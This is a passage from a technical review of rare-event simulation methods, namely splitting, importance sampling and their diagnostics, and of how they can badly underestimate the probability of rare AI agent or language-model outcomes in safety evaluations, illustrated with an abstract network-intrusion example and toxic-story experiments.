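When the coupling is strong, x and y change together, and there is only one path between the wells. The researchers ran 100 copies and a million repetitions with each of four score functions. At every temperature, the four sets of estimates had overlapping confidence intervals and fluctuated by similar amounts. They also agreed with direct sampling of 600 million runs at the three temperatures where crossings were common enough to count.

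When the coupling is weak, either quantity can move ahead of the other, which creates two mirror-image channels. Three of the score functions treat x and y alike, and their estimates remained stable. The fourth was x alone, so it scored a run higher when x led than when y led. Its estimates fluctuated much more, whether 10, 100 or 1,000 copies were used. The probability was about the same as in the single-path case, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

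Bréhier and colleagues derived a criterion for a good score function from both experiments. The runs that reach a given level should be divided among the routes in roughly the same proportions whichever level it is. The first level in the network example violates this badly, since the ratio of route A to route B changes from 1,000 to 1 at the foothold to 1 to 10 at the end. A score close to each state's true chance of success would be a good choice, but that chance is usually what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Bréhier and colleagues also mention adaptive methods that improve the score function after each round of splitting. These methods can learn from routes found in earlier rounds, so a route missing from all of those rounds remains a problem.

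Bréhier and colleagues cite Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) for the term "apparent bias". *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, the 1998 paper, examined when splitting fails and showed that the levels have to fit the most likely path to the event. In the network example, the most likely path to a foothold is route A, but the most likely path to full control is route B, so a level defined by the foothold selects the wrong runs. The paper also gave necessary conditions for splitting to be asymptotically optimal, which roughly means that the work for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. Fitting the levels to the most likely path does not guarantee efficiency, because splitting often fails to meet these conditions even then.

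### Importance sampling aimed at one route

Importance sampling can miss a route to the event when the proposal makes one route common and another even rarer than before. Glasserman and Wang published counterexamples in 1997, and Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) re-examined one of them in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. In it, S is the sum of m independent random steps. Each step is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1, so its mean is 0.5. The event is that S/m is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5.

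For ten steps, p is about 0.9%. The downward route has a probability of about 0.007%, which is less than 1% of the total. It seems natural to aim at the upward route, with a proposal under which the steps average 1.5. The importance weight of a run is then

w = exp(−0.618 S + 0.637 m).

With m = 10, a run that just qualifies has a weight of 0.055 on the upward route (S = 15) and about 6.2 million on the downward route (S = −15). Under the proposal, fewer than one run in 90 billion qualifies on the downward route, but if a sample of 10,000 runs did include one, the estimated probability would be above 600.

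That possibility dominates the variance. With 10,000 samples, this estimator has a relative error of at least 22, compared with 0.11 for direct sampling. Glasserman and Wang proved that the problem gets worse as the number of steps grows, even though the downward route contributes a shrinking share of p. A proposal that covers both directions avoids this problem.

Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis*, point out that splitting is safer than importance sampling in one respect, because its weights cannot exceed 1, while importance weights have no such limit. They also warn that the instability of a poor importance sampling scheme may not show in the results until after a massive amount of data has been generated.

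### When missing a route does little harm

Bai and colleagues used the same example to argue that the variance can be misleading. They compared the one-directional estimator, using 10,000 samples, with an estimator that covers both directions, for sums of 10, 30, 50 and 100 steps. The two performed almost equally well. Over 100,000 repetitions, the one-directional estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time for ten steps and close to 95% of the time for the three longer sums, where the event is rarer. At 100 steps, p is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the neglected direction contributes less than a billionth of a billionth of it.

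This is consistent with Glasserman and Wang, because the variance includes outcomes that would occur once in billions of samples, and an experiment with 10,000 samples will almost certainly not contain one. Bai and colleagues therefore propose a different criterion, probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to p with high probability at a moderate sample size, whatever the relative error.

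They proved that a proposal can neglect some routes and still meet this criterion under three conditions. As the event gets rarer, the share of p that comes from the covered routes must approach 100%. The proposal must be efficient for those routes. The expected number of samples that land on the neglected routes must also approach zero, which limits the sample size. In the standard setting of large deviations theory, where the probability of each route falls exponentially, aiming at the event's most likely point is enough if that point is strictly more likely than its rivals and the sample size grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. An evaluator who draws too many samples eventually hits a neglected route and gets an enormous weight.

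Under these conditions the estimate still omits the neglected routes in almost every experiment, but this is harmless because their share of p is negligible. If several points are tied for most likely, the proposal has to cover all of them. Bai and colleagues showed this with a ten-step random walk that can cross a threshold in either direction with equal probability. In the rarest case, an estimator that covered both directions gave (1.93 ± 0.24) × 10⁻⁷. One aimed at a single direction gave (0.94 ± 0.06) × 10⁻⁷, which is about half the right value but has a narrower interval.

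They describe such an estimate as acceptable when only the order of magnitude matters. That is reasonable for two equally likely routes, because missing one makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2. In the network example, missing route B makes it too low by a factor of 11, and the error would be larger if route B were more dominant.

Some of their favourable results also have a second explanation. In a version of the random walk that can cross only upwards, the walk can exceed the threshold at any of its ten steps, and each step has its own most likely way of doing so. In the rarest case, a proposal aimed only at the most likely of these ten ways gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, and one aimed at all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸. The other nine ways, as Bai and colleagues first divided them, contributed between 15% and 26% of p, depending on the size of the steps, which would be too much to ignore.

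However, between 0.4% and 1.4% of the samples (39 to 141 out of 10,000) landed on those nine ways anyway. The proposal was not designed for these routes, but it reached them because they resemble the one it was designed for. When Bai and colleagues redrew the division to isolate the part that the proposal did miss, that part made up less than one ten-millionth of p. This experiment supports leaving nearby routes out of a proposal's design. It is weaker evidence about routes that have little in common with the ones covered, as with a guessed password and a software flaw.

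### Can an evaluator know that the missed routes are unimportant?

The first of the three conditions concerns the share of p on routes the proposal does not cover. Bai and colleagues could check it in the random-walk examples because they had a formula for the most likely point of every route. In another experiment, they estimated how often random noise makes a small neural network misclassify a handwritten digit. They used an optimization program that finds the most likely noise pattern that changes the answer, excludes a region around it, and searches for the next. If the program solves each step exactly, no remaining pattern that changes the answer is more likely than the one it just found.

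Even so, the program took a week to find 100 such patterns, and the researchers did not know how many more there were. The most likely pattern and its surroundings accounted for about 80% of the failures, and the rest were spread over many other patterns. Including as many as 40 more patterns in the proposal did not noticeably change the estimate. The estimates also agreed with direct sampling of ten million cases wherever failures were common enough to count. These checks are good evidence for that network, but they depend on the noise having a known normal distribution, the network being simple enough for exact optimization, and the problem having less rare versions that direct sampling could check.

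An evaluator testing an AI agent would need a comparable guarantee for attempts that consist of many dependent steps. A list of known attack methods does not provide one, because it may omit a method that only this agent would find. Showing that each unexplored route is less likely than the best known one is not enough either, because many unlikely routes together can add more to the event's probability than the likeliest route does.

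Bai and colleagues recommend probabilistic efficiency mainly for problems where finding every important region is infeasible. They warn of the risk of underestimation and consider the older variance-based criteria safer when an evaluator can find all the important regions. In practice, though, evaluators are often most tempted to neglect routes in problems where nobody can list them all.

An evaluator can't tell from the estimates alone whether a route has been missed. Suppose the software flaw in the network example led to full control only once in ten billion times instead of once in ten. Route B would then be negligible, and 10⁻⁶ would be the right answer. In the 99% of experiments where no run finds the flaw, the evaluator would get the same data in both cases.

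## Can error bars, diagnostics or repeated runs reveal the undershoot?

Researchers usually report an estimate with an error bar calculated from the same runs. If those runs contain none of the rare large values that bring the average up to p, both the estimate and the error bar are too small, so a low estimate looks more precise than it is.

### Why low estimates get narrow error bars

Suppose an evaluator uses direct sampling and makes enough attempts to expect five successes. The usual standard error of a count k is √k. The usual 95% upper confidence bound, which should exceed the true value in 95% of experiments, is k + 1.645√k. With two successes, the bound is 4.3, below the true value of five. Two or fewer successes occur in 12.5% of experiments, so the bound is too low 12.5% of the time instead of 5%. The matching lower bound, k − 1.645√k, is too high only with 11 or more successes,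 which happens 1.4% of the time. An evaluator who sees no successes gets a standard error of zero.

The same thing happens with other right-skewed estimates. For n independent estimates, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance equals the average cubed deviation from the true mean, divided by n. A long tail of large values makes this covariance positive, so the sample mean and sample variance tend to be low together. Their correlation is close to 1 in direct sampling of a rare event and 0.58 for log-normal estimates with s = 1.

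The width of the error bar is also limited. Estimates of a probability are never negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. The standard error of the mean therefore cannot exceed the mean, and the usual upper bound is at most 2.645 times the mean. If the mean is below about 0.38p, the upper bound is below p. In the earlier example of 100 averaged estimates with s = 3, there was a 37% chance that none came from the highest 1%, and the average was then about 0.25p. Even the widest possible error bar would put the upper bound at only about 0.66p.

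*Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, by Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, describes a frequent problem in rare-event simulation. The sample variance is very likely to be orders of magnitude too small, and has a very small chance of being extremely large.

### The skewness correction

A standard approximation, the Edgeworth expansion, shows how far the coverage of an upper bound falls short. Write γ for the skewness of a single estimate (its average cubed deviation divided by the cube of its standard deviation). For n independent estimates, the usual upper bound exceeds the true value with a probability of about

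1 − α − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n),

where 1 − α is the stated coverage, z is the matching normal quantile and φ is the standard normal density. For a 95% bound, z is 1.645 and the coverage is about 0.95 − 0.11γ/√n. The lower bound gains what the upper bound loses. A two-sided interval can therefore have nearly the right coverage overall, while almost all of its failures are cases in which the true value lies above it.

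In direct sampling, γ/√n is about 1/√(np). With 100 expected successes, the upper bound covers the true value about 93.9% of the time. With five, the formula gives 90.1%, but the actual coverage is 87.5%, partly because counts are whole numbers.

The table shows how many log-normal estimates an evaluator needs to estimate the mean with a 10% standard error, to estimate the variance with a 10% standard error, and to get a 95% upper bound whose coverage, according to the formula, is at least 94%.

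| s | Mean | Variance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 790 | 370 |
| 1 | 170 | 11,300 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 5,400 | 920 million | 21 million |

At s = 2, the mean is reasonably accurate long before anyone could confirm this from the data.

An evaluator cannot correct the bound by estimating the skewness γ from the same runs. The skewness of a sample of n values is always below √n, so the calculated correction cannot exceed 11 percentage points, and it is close to zero until the large values appear. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which Tuffin and colleagues use, sets a strict limit on the coverage error, but it depends on the true third moment, which is just as hard to estimate.

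### Criteria based on higher moments

Many papers on rare-event methods prove that an estimator has bounded relative error, meaning that its relative error stays below some limit however rare the event becomes. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues) explains why this does not make the error bars reliable. The proof concerns the true variance, but an evaluator has to use the sample variance, whose accuracy depends on higher moments. The paper defines the relative moment of order k as the average of (estimate/p)ᵏ and examines whether it also stays bounded as the event becomes rarer. For k = 2, this is the same as bounded relative error. The accuracy of the sample variance generally depends on the moment with k = 4. For log-normal estimates with s = 2, the relative moment is 55 for k = 2 and 26 billion for k = 4.

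In a short earlier version, Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues (2007) worked out what this requires of importance sampling in a model of a machine with very reliable parts. Suppose that parts fail with probabilities of about 0.001 and that the whole machine fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁶. A side route to failure has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or a thousandth of the total. The relative error stays bounded even if the proposal produces this route only about once in a million runs. For k = 4, the proposal has to produce it about once in 10,000 runs. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

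Missing the side route hardly changes the estimate. But if the proposal produces that route once in a million runs, each such run has a weight of about 1,000p, and the route adds about p² to the variance of a single run. That variance alone gives a single run a relative error of 1, yet an experiment with 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the route.

These criteria exclude proposals that neglect a main route, because in this model a proposal meets them only if the main routes stay common under it. An analyst proves this from the known probability of every failure and repair. The criteria cannot be checked from a simulation's output, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI agent might succeed.

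### Effective sample size and weight dispersion

For importance sampling, the most common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. In Owen's first attempt at the project-planning problem, one run out of 10,000 had 43% of the total weight, so the effective sample size was below 5.4. The diagnostic works well here because the sample already contains the large weight.

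The effective sample size can be high because the proposal has missed part of the event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small artificial example in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train altered copies of language models to serve as proposals, and they needed to tell whether a proposal was neglecting some of the outputs that count as the event. An obvious measure is the dispersion of the weights of successful runs, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. Statisticians call this a chi-square divergence, and the effective sample size is a function of it. In the example, the proposal rarely samples one side of the event. Most batches miss that side entirely, so the dispersion calculated from them is far below its true value.

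Suppose, for example, that each side accounts for half of p, but only one in 10,000 of the proposal's successes falls on the neglected side. Within each side, all successes have the same weight. The true dispersion is then about 2,500. A batch with 128 successes has a 98.7% chance of containing none from the neglected side. In that case all its weights are equal, so the measured dispersion is zero and the effective sample size is 128, the maximum, even though the estimate misses half of p. The true dispersion is large because the proposal so rarely samples the neglected side, and that rarity also means that few batches reveal the problem.

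Yang and colleagues found that estimates of a different measure, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, were close to the true value in most batches. This measure averages ln(Q/P) over the proposal's successes, with both distributions restricted to the event. It therefore depends mainly on outputs that the proposal often produces, which makes it stable but insensitive to outputs the proposal neglects. In the invented example its true value is 0.69, and it would still be about 0.69 if the proposal never produced the neglected side. Calculating it also requires the event's true probability, which is known only in an artificial example. Yang and colleagues use a related quantity to stop proposals from becoming too narrow during training, but they say it does not guarantee coverage of the whole event.

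### The shape of the tail

A more informative diagnostic extrapolates from the largest weights. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of other distributions, to the largest weights in a sample (300 out of 10,000, for instance). Its shape parameter k is larger for longer tails. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance. Between 0.5 and about 0.7 the variance is infinite, but they still found the estimates useful after smoothing the largest weights. Above 0.7 they recommend a warning, because the estimates converge too slowly and the error bars are unreliable.

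This diagnostic can detect the skew from multiplying many uncertain factors. For log-normal weights with s = 3, the 300 largest of 10,000 look like a tail with k around 1, so the evaluator gets a warning even though the true variance is finite. The evaluator should apply the test to the weights of successful runs, since only these enter the estimate. In the six-choice example, a run with six wrong choices has a weight of 34 and a success has a weight of 0.000064, so the largest weights overall give no information about the successes.

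The final version of the paper, by Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), describes the diagnostic as useful for any Monte Carlo estimator, which includes repeated splitting estimates. But with 20 repetitions, the 2017 preprint's rule would use only four values to fit the tail. If every run has missed the same route, the largest values come from the routes already found, and extrapolating from them can't reveal the missing one. In the invented example with two sides, most samples have no tail to fit because all their weights are equal.

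Smoothing the weights does not help with a missed route either. The method replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, capped at the largest weight in the sample.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces the formula for the standard error with a simulation. The evaluator draws many new samples from the recorded estimates, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means as the uncertainty. No resampled mean can exceed the largest recorded estimate. In the network example, where most repetitions find only the password route, bootstrapping 20 low estimates gives a narrow interval around the wrong value, as the formula does.

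If one of the 20 estimates includes the software flaw, the overall mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which contains the true value, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But 36% of the resamples omit that estimate, and their means are still about 10⁻⁶, the earlier wrong answer.

Mostofian and Zuckerman (2019), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Small-Sample, High Log-Variance Data*, warned of this for small sets of estimates that range over several orders of magnitude, such as simulated rates of protein folding. They found that the bootstrap assigns too much probability to very low means. The Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every recorded value a random weight and so never drops one completely, was more reliable. Neither method could correct for a sample whose mean was too low.

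Resampling can also make a data set look larger than it is. Yang and colleagues used it to extend 64,000 stored runs to as many as 256,000 and project how accuracy would improve. They caution that the projection can be wrong when the stored runs lack rare contributions.

### Tests for false convergence

Engineers who simulate radiation shielding have long called the problem false convergence. MCNP, a widely used radiation-transport program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies ten statistical checks to a result. The mean should not drift during the second half of the simulation. The relative error should be below 10% (5% for some detectors) and shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of particles. The "variance of the variance", which measures how uncertain the error bar is, should meet similar requirements. The efficiency of the calculation should stay steady,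 and the frequency of large contributions should fall quickly enough with their size for the variance to be finite, which corresponds to k below 0.5 in the Pareto fit.

These checks are stricter than checking the error bar. In direct sampling, the variance of the variance is about 1 divided by the number of successes, so it falls below the limit of 0.1 only after more than ten successes. The first large contribution disturbs several of the checks at once, so a user who was about to stop will usually notice.

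Error bars and diagnostics may all look fine until the software flaw appears in a run. An evaluator who repeats the network experiment 60 times has a 55% chance of never seeing the flaw. The estimate would then be 11 times too low, but the estimated relative error would be only about 4% and the variance of the variance about 0.03, with both shrinking at the expected rates.

### Watching the estimate as the sample grows

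Some researchers keep sampling until the relative variance calculated from the data falls below a target. Choi and Glynn show why this rule can make them stop too early. The runs that contribute most to the estimate may come from a different region than those that contribute most to its variance. When the sample is large enough to reach the first region but not the second, the measured variance is temporarily small.

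They propose a different measure, logarithmic relative accuracy, which describes how fast the relative error shrinks as the sample grows. Their example is a sum of n standard normal steps whose average can exceed 1 or fall below −1.2, with a proposal aimed only at the upper exit. The error shrinks as usual at first, then levels off because the estimate for the upper exit is already accurate and the remaining error comes from the unexplored lower exit. With 20 steps, their formula gives a plateau at about 1% error that lasts from about 7,000 samples to about 10²¹, and the calculated error bar would keep narrowing throughout.

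The measure compares the estimate with the true probability, so it is useful for analysing methods, but an evaluator cannot calculate it from a single experiment. The underlying result is that estimates from samples that are too small rise as the sample grows. An evaluator can still check for this rise by dividing 100,000 samples into 100 groups of 1,000 and comparing the median of the group estimates with the overall estimate. (The mean would not help, since it always equals the overall estimate.) In the earlier example with a threshold of 5 and a proposal centred at 10, the median would typically be about 1,000 times lower, which shows that groups of 1,000 are far too small and that 100,000 may be as well.

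The check is less useful for detecting a missed route. In the network example, the median estimate stays near 10⁻⁶ for any group size up to about 6,900 starting runs, so it seems to have stopped climbing long before the runs find the main route.

### How many repetitions are enough?

If a single run of the procedure finds a route with probability q, n independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding the route takes 299 runs if q = 1%, 2,995 if q = 0.1%, and about 3/q in general. After 20 runs, an evaluator cannot rule out, at the 95% level, an unseen route that each run has up to a 14% chance of finding.

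This calculation is useful for planning only if the evaluator has some idea of q, which is unknown for a route nobody has thought of. A route with a small q can still be important. In the network example, the software flaw appears in 1% of repetitions but accounts for 91% of p.

Agreement between repetitions is weak evidence for the same reason. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that changes a language model's answers step by step, in several parallel chains, to raise their scores. For three events with true probabilities between 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, none of the 128,000 answers examined for each event contained it, so the estimates were zero. Yang and colleagues point out that such chains can still pass the standard Gelman–Rubin check. The check compares the differences between chains with the variation within them, and chains that have all missed the event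 agree closely.

With few repetitions, the worse of two estimators can also look better. The usual measure is the average squared relative error. An estimate that is too low adds at most 1 to the sum, while an estimate of 100p adds 9,801. An estimator that mostly undershoots can therefore score well until one of its rare overshoots appears. Yang and colleagues saw this with an event whose probability was about 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates for this event were the worst in the comparison, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure they showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues prefer to report the largest error, in orders of magnitude, after excluding the worst 5% of repetitions. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, and their measure can be used only when the true value is known.

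### Changing the score function

Calculating another statistic from the same runs adds no new observations, but repeating the estimate with a different score function or proposal can produce runs that the first version would almost never have generated. In the two-channel experiment, the problem became visible when the confidence intervals for different score functions did not overlap.

When two unbiased methods disagree, the higher estimate is usually more trustworthy. Suppose one gives 10⁻⁶ and the other 10⁻⁴. If the true probability p were 10⁻⁶ or less, the second method would return 10⁻⁴ or more at most 1% of the time, by Markov's inequality. There is no such limit on how often the first method can be 100 times too low. If the evaluator tried ten score functions and picked the highest result, the 1% limit rises to 10%.

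Agreement is harder to interpret, because the methods may miss the same things. In the network example, an evaluator might score runs first by the number of accounts they have broken into, and then by the number of machines they can reach. Both scores are zero for a run that has identified the server's software version but not yet used the flaw. Two estimates of 10⁻⁶ would then agree even though neither method had explored route B. A score function that rewards any unusual knowledge of the server would be a better second choice, but the evaluator has to suspect that such knowledge matters.

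### Testing on events of known probability

The other strong check is to run the method on an event whose probability is known. The evaluator can then measure the undershoot without relying on the method's own error bars.

Yang and colleagues found a way to do this for very rare outputs of language models. In the simplest case, the event is that a particular "target" token appears somewhere in the answer. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't produce. The researchers had the unmodified model write about a million answers. For each one, they added up the target token's probability at every position up to and including its first appearance, or to the end of the answer if it never appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. For one event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, the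 estimate had a standard error of 0.74%. The expected number of answers containing the token was only 0.004, so counting them would almost always have found none.

A method that fails such a test is probably unsuitable for harder problems. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test event may lack whatever makes those problems hard. Yang and colleagues trained their proposals for these events to raise the probability of exactly the right token. In a preliminary experiment, they applied a proposal trained on one token to events that it only partly matched. The error grew when other tokens could also produce the event, and when the event required additional tokens. An evaluator who does not know all the ways an agent could complete a task is in a similar position to someone who has trained the proposal on only one of the tokens.

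The evaluator can also test the method on a more common version of the same event, where direct sampling is feasible. This works if the same routes dominate in both versions. Suppose the evaluator first tries an easier network, on which a guessed password leads to full control once in 100 times instead of once in 100,000. Route A then has a probability of 10⁻³, and route B still has 10⁻⁵. Splitting typically returns about 10⁻³, which is 1% too low, and 100,000 direct attempts with about 101 successes would confirm that estimate. But on the real network, the same procedure and settings typically give an estimate 11 times too low.

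### What no check on the runs can show

In the earlier comparison of a harmless software flaw with a dangerous one, the probability that at least one of 20 repetitions of the network experiment finds the flaw is 18%. If none does, the data are the same in both cases, so no diagnostic calculated from them can distinguish the two.

Suppose the results pass the diagnostic 95% of the time when the flaw is harmless and the usual estimate is right. They must then pass at least 77% of the time when the flaw is dangerous and the usual estimate is far too low, because the data differ between the two situations in at most 18% of cases. A stricter diagnostic would lower both pass rates, so it would also reject more correct estimates.

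The same reasoning applies when the evaluator adds more repetitions, other score functions and other proposals. The relevant probability is then the chance that any of them reaches the unknown route. Each addition can raise that chance, but to show that it is high the evaluator needs information from outside the runs, such as a proof about the system or a reason why every route must pass through a stage that the method samples well.

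## How large are the errors when the system is a language model?

Researchers can measure how far an estimate falls below the true probability only if they have a more reliable way to find that probability. Their tests on language models have therefore used small models, events common enough to count directly, and events with a special structure, such as the appearance of a chosen token. The errors in these tests range from a few per cent to complete misses, and most of the largest errors are underestimates.

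### The probability of a single token

Wu and Hilton posed an early version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They draw an input at random, take the model's most likely output token, and ask how often it is a particular target token. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so only the choice of input is random. Parulekar and Liu studied the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), for targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using models with one, two and four layers.

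Some of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. They search for token sequences that trigger the target, then use weights to correct for the search. These estimators can be unbiased in principle, but for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. This error is sampling skew, and a long enough search would correct it.

Another of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, has a true bias. It uses activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output. The method runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every favouring part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million artificial activations. Before the split, it transforms the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, but it then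 treats those components as independent, which is a stronger assumption.

Suppose one input in 10,000 has an unusually large target part, but its remainder is always equally unusual and makes some other token win. The target's true probability is then zero. The method mostly combines the large target part with ordinary remainders, which let the target win, so it returns about one in 10,000. Running more inputs does not correct this error. Parulekar and Liu found that the method mainly overestimates the probabilities of rare tokens.

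Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It generates new activations from a probability distribution fitted to ordinary ones, instead of copying partial answers. This reduces the number of zero estimates, but its accuracy depends on the fit. If the fitted distribution makes extreme activations too rare, the estimates will be too low on average, however many activations the method generates.

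### What should a tenfold error cost?

To compare methods that err in different directions, researchers need a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/estimate − ln(p/estimate) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4.

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, where the constant b makes zeros positive. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on targets of known probability. An evaluator who does not know any of the true probabilities cannot fit these constants, so a method can score well after the correction and still give estimates that are too low in practice.

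Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss that is finite at zero. For a true probability p, the cost of an estimate is the integral

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

from p to the estimate. At each value t along the way, the integral counts the distance from the truth and gives it a weight that is largest near zero. A higher α makes underestimates more expensive relative to overestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the cost of a zero finite. When they average over many events, they multiply each cost by p^(α−2), so that it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to p. An optional further factor gives rarer events more weight.

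The table shows the resulting costs when ε is negligible.

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

If α is 2 and ε is a thousandth of p, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 993, roughly equal to the Itakura–Saito loss for an estimate 1,000 times too low.

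The better method depended on the loss function. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting on activations beat quadratic logit decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest it for cautious audits of catastrophic risks, and their own method where false alarms do a lot of harm. But an upward bias across many tokens in small models does not guarantee that the next estimate will be too high.

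Their loss is "proper", which means that a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting their best estimate of the probability. An unbiased estimator may still not get the best score. Suppose an unbiased estimator has log-normal estimates with s = 1, and someone multiplies all of them by the same constant. The average Itakura–Saito loss is lowest when the constant is 2.7, the average squared error of the logarithm when it is 1.6, and the average squared error when it is 0.37. An upward bias reduces the first two losses because it offsets the skew. Making the typical estimate even lower reduces the squared error because it shrinks the rare large estimates.

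### Toxic stories

The other 2026 studies keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to the event. Liu and colleagues tested their weighted ensemble on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The model added 20 tokens to a given opening, and the event occurred if a classifier's toxicity score for the text exceeded a threshold. Each run used 14,336 partial answers and regrouped them every four tokens. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,048,576 ordinary answers.

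For one opening, this direct sample gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the weighted ensemble's results for different ways of grouping the partial answers.

| Grouping | Runs that returned zero | Mean estimate | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 6% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Final-layer activations, later the score | 3% | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
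| Third-layer and final-layer activations, later the score | 6% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Third-layer activations, later the score | 9% | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

With random grouping, 91% of runs returned zero, yet the mean was too high. Liu and colleagues report using 40 random seeds, but the zero rates for this opening are all multiples of 1/34, so the figures seem to come from 34 runs, 31 of which returned zero. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with the other three runs each giving an estimate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 20 times too high. Copying and merging at random did worse than direct sampling, which would return zero only 84% of the time with 14,336 answers.

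The versions guided by activations rarely returned zero, but their standard deviations were 1.5 to 2.5 times the mean. If their estimates were log-normal, the median would be about 0.4 to 0.55 times the true probability, and 71% to 76% of runs would come out too low. Avoiding zeros therefore solves only part of the problem. Grouping by the toxicity score returned zero in only 6% of runs, but its variance was more than twice that of direct sampling with the same number of answers.

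The direct sample contained only about 13 toxic stories, which gives a 95% interval for the true probability of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. That interval includes four of the five means in the table and nearly reaches the fifth. Liu and colleagues report errors of 1% for one version and 50% for another, measured from the mean over all runs, but 13 toxic stories are too few to tell which version was closer to the truth.

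For another opening, the weighted ensemble's error bar was far too narrow. The direct sample put the probability at 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, based on about 23 toxic stories. Grouping by the toxicity score gave a mean of 0.27 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. The usual 95% upper bound from those runs is 0.48 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the direct estimate. Liu and colleagues used the variance among runs to calculate how much more efficient each version was than direct sampling. This version got a factor of 23.6, the highest of the versions compared, because its runs included so few large estimates.

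### Skew across many versions of the method

Liu and colleagues tried 32 versions of the activation-based grouping on each of four openings. The versions differed in which activations they used and when they switched to the toxicity score. All are unbiased in theory, so their results should scatter around the same value, and together they show the skew more clearly than any single version does. The table gives each version's mean over all its runs, divided by the direct estimate.

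| Direct estimate | Toxic stories in the direct sample | Versions below the direct estimate | Median of the 32 results | Mean of the 32 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 21 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 21 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 95 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Of the 128 results, 88 were too low, even though each was an average of dozens of runs. For the rarest event, the median was 0.62 of the direct estimate, but a few high results made the mean almost exactly right. The highest was 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation across runs more than five times as large. With so few runs, such a large ratio is possible only if one run's estimate dominates. That estimate must have been about 2 × 10⁻³, more than 150 times the direct estimate, while the others averaged about half the direct estimate.

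For the event with 23 toxic stories in the direct sample, seven of the 32 versions gave a mean at least five times too low, and the worst was 17 times too low. No version gave a mean more than about three times too high.

Liu and colleagues recommend averaging the final-layer activations over all the tokens written so far, because this version was comparatively reliable across the openings. They could choose it because they had reference values, but someone estimating a new probability would have to choose without knowing which version would do well.

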